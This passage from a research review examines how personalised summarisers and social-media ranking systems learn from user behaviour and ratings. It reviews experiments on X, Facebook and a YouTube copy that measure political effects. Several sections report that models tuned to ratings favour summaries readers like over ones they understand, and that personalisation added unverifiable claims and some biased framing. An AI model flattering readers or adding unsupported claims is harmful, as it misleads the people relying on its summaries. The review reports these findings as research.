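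With simulated users, both learning methods beat the third version after one edit but did not improve further over 20 articles. The human participants edited ten summaries each, and for them the method that used past pairs brought no significant improvement. Editing did fall among those whose system kept a written list, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to have mostly cut sentences without rewriting. Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue and concluded that neither method had helped.

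The written preferences had gaps too. GPT-4o recorded that one user had "shortened the summary significantly" but not the length before or after, so later summaries were no shorter. It also recorded little about which parts people removed or why.

Unedited text is a more basic problem, because the reader may have been satisfied with it or may not have bothered to edit it. Of the 64 people who finished the human experiment, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. A commercial tool that counted unedited text as a success would have recorded those 16 as satisfied. Even among the remaining 30 people, ratings of a summary correlated only weakly with how much they edited it (−0.32).

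Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of PRELUDE in 2024. They argued that an existing draft influences the person editing it, who may settle for an acceptable text instead of the one they would have written. Asking people to write their own summaries would avoid this, but the tool is meant to save them that work.

### Profiles, memory and ratings

A system also has to store what it has learned. It can keep past examples and retrieve those most like the current task, or it can condense a user's history into a written profile. *MIRROR* (2026) includes a prompt for writing such a profile, which instructs a language model to read a person's past writing and report on their preferences, including what content they select and how much detail they give. The method then cuts the profile to a fixed length, so the profile, itself a summary, may leave something out.

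Such profiles can draw on different kinds of user history. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes tests on click histories and conversations, with tasks ranging from recommending an item to writing a reply. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) concerns summarisers trained on which articles people clicked and which they skipped. Clicks are easier to collect than edits, but they are less useful for learning what a reader wants from a summary. Someone who opens an article about a rail strike shows that she is interested in the strike, but not whether she wants the union's argument, the minister's reply or just the list of cancelled trains.

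Commercial daily briefings combine several of these sources. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, it described a service that prepared updates overnight from a user's chats, stored memory and direct feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating takes only a tap, but it covers the item's topic, length, tone and accuracy at once. The reader may not have checked the accuracy, and she may rate an item highly because it flatters her.

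### Whether personalised summaries help readers

*HyperTrace* (2026) lists the evidence that existing benchmarks use to test personalisation, including the answers users selected, model answers and scores from reward models. This evidence can show whether an output resembles what a user is supposed to like, but it does not directly measure whether the reader has understood the source.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the assistant has to discover what the user wants by asking. Each simulated user has a text, such as a news article or a patent, and three hidden preferences about how to summarise it. The assistant asks one question at a time, for up to ten turns, and the user answers truthfully. After each answer the assistant writes a summary, and a judge checks whether it meets all three preferences. This is a fair test of whether an assistant can ask useful questions,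 but the simulated users already know what they want. Yan and colleagues built their click-based system partly because they thought people often discover what interests them only when they read the summary.

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then used the conversation to write a personalised summary. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 for the expert summaries and 9.83 for the personalised ones. Twenty-seven participants did better with personalisation and 13 did worse.

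The personalised text may not explain all of the improvement. Participants had already discussed those studies with the chatbot and could have learned the answers there. The two sets of summaries also differed in length and style, and everyone read the expert versions first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also looked at the five people whose scores fell most and found that some of the conversations had led to speculation or drifted from the main findings.

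Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how faithful the text seemed to the research. Yet these ratings were almost uncorrelated with comprehension. A system trained on such ratings would learn to write summaries that people like, but this evidence suggests the training would do little to improve comprehension.

Chan and colleagues then had five language models write summaries with and without information about the reader. Given a structured profile, GPT-5.2 covered 56.4 per cent of the questions readers had asked, up from 42.5 per cent without one. But the share of its added explanations that a checker could confirm from medical literature fell from 64.2 to 50.9 per cent. The researchers tried six forms of personalisation, and all six lowered this share with every model. Each form also lowered the share of simplified claims that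 the original abstract supported, though usually by much less.

An explanation that the checker couldn't confirm may still be true, because the checker, GPT-5.2, was given only five short extracts for each claim. Still, the results were consistent across models. A plausible cause is that fitting a summary to a reader often means adding background that the source doesn't contain, and each addition could be wrong.

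How the profile is written can also affect whether a summary is biased. Qwen3-4B, a small model, introduced or amplified biased framing in 6.5 per cent of its summaries when the researchers gave it a reader's details as a first-person life story, and in none when it received the same details as a structured list.

### Leaving things out

Leaving something out of a summary hides it more thoroughly than ranking it low in a feed. A feed usually hides a post by ranking it low, so a determined user can still find it by scrolling further or visiting the author's page. To find what a summary left out, the reader has to go back to the source, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

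A summariser also rewrites what it keeps. Freed and colleagues write that the Briefing Assistant could learn to choose between levels of detail, such as "most updates were done" and "7 of 9 updates were done". Both are true, but only the second shows that two updates are outstanding, and neither shows whether the keynote lunch is one of them. The vaguer wording may also leave the conference chair less worried than she should be.

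Some designers have linked summaries to their sources. In the system that Yan and colleagues built, clicking on a sentence opened the original article with that sentence highlighted. The meeting browser let people click through to the audio and video. These links help a reader check what the summary includes, but they can't lead her to a topic the summary never mentions.

Feedback also tends to miss what a summary leaves out. If two summaries omit the same fact, that fact can't affect which one the reader picks. Someone editing a draft can delete a dull sentence without checking the source, but she can restore a missing fact only if she already knows about it. Edits may therefore teach a system to leave out more and only rarely to put something back.

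Suppose a week's log contains 40 events and the draft report mentions five. The manager deletes one, adds nothing and sends the report. She has approved four events and rejected one, but her edits don't show whether she wanted the other 35. A system that treats everything missing from the final report as unwanted would count 36 rejections. Next week it would be even less likely to mention events of those kinds, and the manager would have no reason to notice.

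A briefing tool could counter this by occasionally including an item it would normally omit, much as X gives trial exposure to posts from little-known accounts. But X can put a trial post fifteenth in a long feed, where it is inconspicuous, while a one-sentence trial item takes up a quarter of a four-sentence report.

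## Does behaviour show what people want?

A system that learns from user behaviour treats people's choices, such as a manager deleting a sentence from a draft report or a viewer letting another video play, as evidence of what they want. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference, a concept introduced by Paul Samuelson. If a shopper buys pears when apples cost the same, she presumably prefers pears. Buying takes money and watching takes time, but people can say anything in a questionnaire without spending either. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists often trust choices more than statements, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear.

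Platforms also have experimental evidence in favour of ranking by behaviour. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently kept using platforms more over the long run than people with chronological feeds, and spent more time on them. The full version of his essay, *ranking by engagement* (2023), adds that company leaders care most about this retention and would generally sacrifice a lot of engagement for it. Retention is better evidence of satisfaction than a click, since people who dislike a service can stop using it, although people also return to things they wish they could give up.

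### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away, but the host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A platform that records only how much people consume can't distinguish content they want more of from content they wish they consumed less of.

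The researchers model this by splitting the user into an impulsive part (system 1) and a reflective part (system 2). They count only system 2's valuation as the user's own. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

Suppose a woman watches short videos in the evening. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth *v* to her on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each video there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the video appeals to her impulses, so that she watches another without deciding to. On average,

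videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers the extra ones, which give her nothing and each reduce the net value by *W*. She knows how an evening on the app usually goes, so she doesn't open it if the net value would be negative.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so she wants ten videos. The table shows what happens as the platform picks videos with a stronger impulsive pull. In the third column, their quality stays the same. In the last column, the more compelling videos are also better, and v rises to 1.5 + 0.4p.

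| Impulsive pull (p) | Videos watched | Net value, same quality | Net value, rising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | She stays away | She stays away |

If the platform raises *p* from 0 to 0.8 without improving the videos, her sessions get 40 per cent longer, reaching fourteen videos, while their value to her falls from 5 to 1. If the platform instead found material that held her real interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93, she would also watch fourteen videos, but their value to her would be 7. Session length can't distinguish these cases, and retention doesn't help much because she opens the app in both. She quits the app only when the net value drops below zero, after a long rise in engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the heavy user who suddenly goes "cold turkey" and deletes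 the account.

The last column shows why a platform shouldn't simply try to reduce engagement. Up to p = 0.5, the better videos more than make up for the time she loses, and she starts to lose out only above that.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the problem in their model doesn't come from advertising. A well-meaning third party's browser plug-in would have the same problem if it re-ranked posts by the user's own activity. Because the model is theoretical, it can't show how many people are in this woman's position. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the problem is widespread, because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, and so dominate what systems learn. Her paper presents a framework and a research agenda but no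 new data.

### Why more data would not settle the question

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the reflective part's preferences as the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that anyone who infers wants from behaviour has to make some choice of this kind. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and tries to work out their goals. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all her mistakes. Only the result is observable:

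planner(reward) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Suppose the woman watches restaurant documentaries until one in the morning. She may value them more than sleep, or she may want to sleep but lack self-control. She could also hate the documentaries and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or have no wants at all and act from habit. With a suitable planner (a model of how her wants lead to actions), each of these accounts fits everything she has done and predicts the same thing for tomorrow night, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Whatever a program does for her, there is some possible set of wants under which it falls short of the best choice by at least half as much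 as the worst choice could.

Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing everything the woman wants, and having her planner pursue the reverse of its goals, makes the program hardly any longer. The account in which she wants nothing is among the shortest. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but leave it as a conjecture.

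A recommender can predict clicks without separating what people want from their mistakes, but someone deciding how much those clicks are worth has to make that distinction. X's weighted score depends on such decisions, since viewing and clicking records can't show that a reply is worth ten likes to the person who writes it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They think people share many of them, because we often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data could be sufficient to infer what people want.

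Asking people what they want is an obvious way to add information, but it also relies on an assumption, that their answers are a better guide than their actions.

### What people say about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

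The results suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want. The ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (a standard deviation measures how much the answers vary). The political tweets that the ranking picked scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, and readers judged the people who wrote them to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform.

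The case against inferring what people want from their behaviour is fairly strong for political posts and weak for everything else. The participants in Milli and colleagues' study were younger than Twitter users in general, and more of them were Democrats. They also judged twenty tweets one by one in a survey, which is different from scrolling past them, and the researchers couldn't rule out that participants got tired.

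In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their values instead of their wishes about particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matching the sample to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their views on 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

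They compared these results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. The correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.150. The algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, societal security and obedience to rules, and held back posts expressing care for others and dependability.

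The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The evidence of misalignment is therefore solid only for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues also appear to have estimated one amplification figure per value across many users. If so, the negative average may mean that X generally favoured certain values that many users don't put first, rather than that it misjudged each user's values.

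To explain the mismatch, the researchers looked at what participants did in the day after the extension collected their feeds. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies did not (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans). Since X gives replies much more weight than likes, people who argue with posts they dislike may have caused the algorithm to show them more such posts.

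This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8 per cent of these were replies, which would be about 65. They didn't test whether replying caused the feed to change, and they call for experiments that would.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for likes and reposts. The account also describes the participants as randomly selected, although the researchers used quotas.

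### Whether people's answers are any better

Someone who replies to an opponent may be acting on her values. For example, a user who cares about nature might argue with a post that mocks conservation and be glad she saw it. Epstein and colleagues would still count that post as misaligned with her values. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly whether they wanted such posts, and for political tweets the engagement-based ranking still did worse.

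Asking people what they want has weaknesses too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions. Readers can also misjudge what helps them. Chan and colleagues found that people's ratings of health summaries were almost unrelated to how well they understood the summaries.

A list of interests can be accurate but leave a lot out. A reader who lists politics and sport may also want to know about a flood in her town. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendation, compared the stated interests of 698 users with the categories they clicked on. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked most was on their list. But the overlap between their stated interests and the wider set of their top categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is the number of categories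 on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of three topics with one in common would score 0.2.

How researchers define a gap between what people say they want and what they do affects what they can find. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults saw a mock feed of eight posts and then divided a budget of coins among types of content they wanted more of. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. This definition identifies people who click on worse material than they ask for, but it would miss someone who gives most of her coins to serious reporting but skips it. Economists distrust surveys because of this second kind of behaviour.

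Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a system follows people's ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained a model to predict each answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. Most then received one article chosen by one of the models, while a control group received a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles.

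| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal article also offered to pay 19 per cent more for the service, though nobody actually had to pay. Almost all the benefits in this study are stated opinions, so someone who distrusts stated opinions won't be persuaded. But participants admitted to enjoying the ideal article less, which suggests they weren't just giving respectable answers. The bigger uncertainty is whether people would keep opening an app that followed their ideals, because the experiment recommended only one article to each person, and everyone had to read it whether they had chosen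 to or not.

### How platforms use surveys

Contributors to Lawfare with two decades of experience working in and studying large platforms argue that the debate misdescribes how companies rank content. They say companies don't rank by engagement alone, because a service has to keep its users healthy and informed to last. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, Pinterest combines engagement with in-app surveys and quality assessments, the latter usually made by people labelling content by hand.

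*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) is the best summary of industry practice. It came out of a day-long workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms, who tried to reach a consensus on each of 20 propositions. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that many platforms have trained models to predict how users would answer survey questions about a particular item, such as "How interested are you in this post?", and that using these predictions in ranking can improve retention. The experts also found evidence that engagement from a varied set of users is a useful sign of quality.

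These findings are worth taking seriously because the participants had seen results that companies don't publish. For the same reason, outsiders can't check most of the findings, and people who build ranking systems have some incentive to believe that better signals are also good for business.

Platforms predict survey answers because they can't ask users about everything. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* treats questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality evidence of "true satisfaction", and uses them to correct a ranking model that learns mostly from plentiful clicks and viewing. It assumes that the answers show true satisfaction, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This is probably better than assuming the same of watch time, but the training can't confirm it.

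Survey answers may have little effect on a ranking even when a platform uses them. Suppose a platform scores each video by adding the probability that a viewer will finish it to *w* times the probability that she would call it worth her time. A prank clip has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a cookery lesson has 0.4 and 0.6. The prank ranks higher whenever *w* is below about 0.67. A platform with a *w* of 0.5 could truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction surveys and still put the prank first. Milli and colleagues write that engagement remains the dominant factor in practice, partly because survey answers are scarce.

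### Whether ranking by stated values narrows a feed

Some researchers would use people's stated values directly in ranking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that asks users how they prioritise a complete set of values, again Schwartz's, and uses those priorities to rank their feeds. The set has to be complete because showing more posts about one value leaves less room for posts about others. A user who asks only for more posts about achievement may not realise that she will see fewer about caring for others.

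Epstein and his colleagues have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' own values. He told Stanford HAI that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

Milli and colleagues found some evidence for this worry. They had each participant judge roughly twenty tweets, then built a new feed from the ten that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's ranking did.

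Earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. The results may differ because people favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, and would correct this if asked what they wanted to see, but favour their own party deliberately.

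The narrowing may also depend on which posts the system can choose from. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to show. Many tweets also tied, because participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility. It also no longer showed people more from their own side than the engagement-based or chronological feeds did.

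## How much do these systems change what people think and do?

Neither Milli and colleagues' survey nor Epstein and colleagues' comparison of feeds with values could show whether months of reading a feed had changed anyone. A system can affect what people see, what they do on the service (how long they stay, whom they follow, what they share), and what they believe or do elsewhere (such as how they vote or what they buy). An effect on one of these is weak evidence of an effect on the next. Any change in ranking alters what people see, and many also alter what they do on the service, but effects on beliefs are much harder to find.

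The effects of these systems are also hard to separate from users' existing tastes. Suppose a survey shows that people with conservative feeds hold conservative views. The feeds may have persuaded them, or the system may have learned what they already liked. Because recommenders are designed to match content to taste, this pattern would appear even if feeds never changed anyone's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers assign feeds at random, so that two large groups start with about the same mix of views. If their views differ later, the feed is the likely cause, provided that similar people drop out of both groups.

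### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, and 4,965 completed the study. The researchers paid each participant to use either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 3,759 participants had been using For You, the default, and 1,206 had been using Following, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

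| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held an anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

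The differences between the first two columns are all statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. The coin toss matters because people who had chosen a chronological feed were older on average, more often white and more likely to have been to college. Among people who kept their usual feed, the gap on the Trump question was 3.8 points (23.4 against 19.6 per cent), and part of it could come from these differences between users.

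When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, they found that turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Turning the algorithm off produced a change of 0.02, which was not significant. An equal and opposite effect would have been −0.12. The part of the study that tested switching off had three times as many people, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference.

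Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in the feed under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

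This may explain the unequal effects. A Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so anyone who followed new accounts through the algorithm keeps seeing their posts after turning it off. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

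The experiment tested this plausible explanation only in part. The paper's abstract describes users who continue to follow conservative activists after switching the algorithm off, and Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, repeats this in his account of the study. But the people who started following these accounts during the experiment never switched the algorithm back off. The researchers inferred the lasting effect by combining results from two groups, one that turned the algorithm on and another that turned it off.

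Those two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways. People who choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they read, and may react differently when they lose that control. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

### Meta's election experiments

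The result on X changes how to read the best-known study that found no political effect, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, the researchers studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and moved a random group to chronological feeds for three months.

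Guess and colleagues report that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that two related experiments with Meta didn't change people's political attitudes either. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts.

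Gauthier and colleagues note that participants in the Meta study had been using the algorithm before the study began. Guess and colleagues therefore measured the effect of turning it off, and found no change in opinions. Turning the algorithm off on X didn't change opinions either. The Meta result gives no evidence that the algorithm had influenced people in earlier years, but it can't rule that out.

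Researchers have also disputed whether the chronological feed was compared with Meta's usual algorithm. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes made the algorithmic feed look better than it normally was. The random assignment is still valid, because both groups came from the same pool of users. But if the emergency ranking was unusually strict with unreliable sources, that may partly explain why the chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. The null result on attitudes would likewise apply to the emergency version of the algorithm, and the ordinary version could have done the same or more harm.

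Experiments in which people leave Facebook have found some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced polarisation and one from 2020 that reduced reported net votes for Trump, although the second effect did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. These results fit the idea that the influence comes from the accounts people follow, since people who leave stop seeing those too. But leaving also removes friends' posts and advertisements and frees up time, so these experiments can't show how much the ranking contributed.

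### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the topics, sources and popularity of the posts. In the summer of 2024, a team led from Stanford University changed only one kind of content, using a browser extension that intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and reordered it before it appeared (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

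A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. They then ran two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. A control group in each experiment kept its normal feed.

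| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100, day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The survey after the study showed the change in warmth but not the effects on anger and sadness, so those two effects were probably short-lived. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

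Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with roughly three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States. The comparison makes the change sound dramatic because the national average moves slowly, by about 0.7 of a degree a year on their figures. For one person, the change is about 2 degrees, for example from 30 to 32. That is still a lot for one week, but nobody measured whether it lasted.

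Removing nearly all the hostile posts and adding about a quarter more had effects of similar size, which is odd. People may react more strongly to a few extra posts attacking their opponents than to the absence of such posts. The similarity could also be due to chance. The plausible ranges are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for removing posts and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for adding them, so one effect could be several times as large as the other.

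This method is attractive to platforms because it might reduce hostility without losing users. The 2024 version of the paper reports no statistically significant change in time spent, replies, likes or reposts. But people shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of what they saw, against 0.52 per cent in their control group. The experiment couldn't distinguish this doubling from chance, so it is poor evidence that engagement would stay the same, although Piccardi and colleagues think any effect would be small.

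### Choosing videos on a copy of YouTube

Critics have long claimed that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers, either by mostly showing them videos they agree with (a filter bubble) or by leading them to increasingly extreme ones (a rabbit hole). For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four studies.

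In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. One version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while the other recommended three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12 points. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video also stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only detectable changes were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative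 video, both in the same study. The studies were large enough to reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04.

These results are good evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations can change many people's politics. They are weaker evidence about the influence of the videos themselves, because people watched such similar videos on the two versions of the site. A 12 per cent change across four choices is about half a video, and liberals' viewing changed by only a quarter of a video.

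The first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates who then got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the difference was too small to detect. The recommendations may therefore have mattered by determining whether later videos reinforced or offset the first. However, detecting an effect in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the effect differed between them.

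The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues stress that these results don't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. They also based the recommendations on real connections between YouTube videos, not on participants' viewing histories.

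### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and year | Length of treatment | What changed | Effect on opinions or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | None detected |
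| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Algorithmic to chronological | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts in the algorithmic feed | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 2021 to 2024 | About 23 minutes | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | None in most tests |

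Length of exposure can't explain why some experiments change people's feelings about the other party and others don't. Piccardi and colleagues changed those feelings in a week, but Guess and colleagues saw no change in three months. What the researchers changed in the feed seems to matter more. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing only the political leaning of what people see often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that when X's algorithm shifted the political mix of the feed, people's opinions on current events changed but their dislike of the other party did not.

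The other main reason is probably what people had seen before the experiment. The clearest change in political opinions was among people who had been avoiding the algorithm. The results from X are consistent with this. On the question about Zelensky, the three groups that had used the algorithm before or during the study ended up between 40 and 41 per cent, while the group that had kept to the chronological feed was at 33 per cent.

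The platform and the date are harder to assess because they change together. Politics makes up a large part of X. Roughly half the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Someone who uses Instagram to look at kitchens has less political content for an algorithm to rearrange. Elon Musk's ownership of X is another possible factor, since he bought the company before the 2023 experiment. But Graham cites a study from before the purchase that found Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

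Graham also reports that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, far more than for other accounts, and treats this as evidence of bias in the algorithm. But this is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised experiment. Musk endorsed Trump on the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, so his posts might have attracted far more attention under any ranking.

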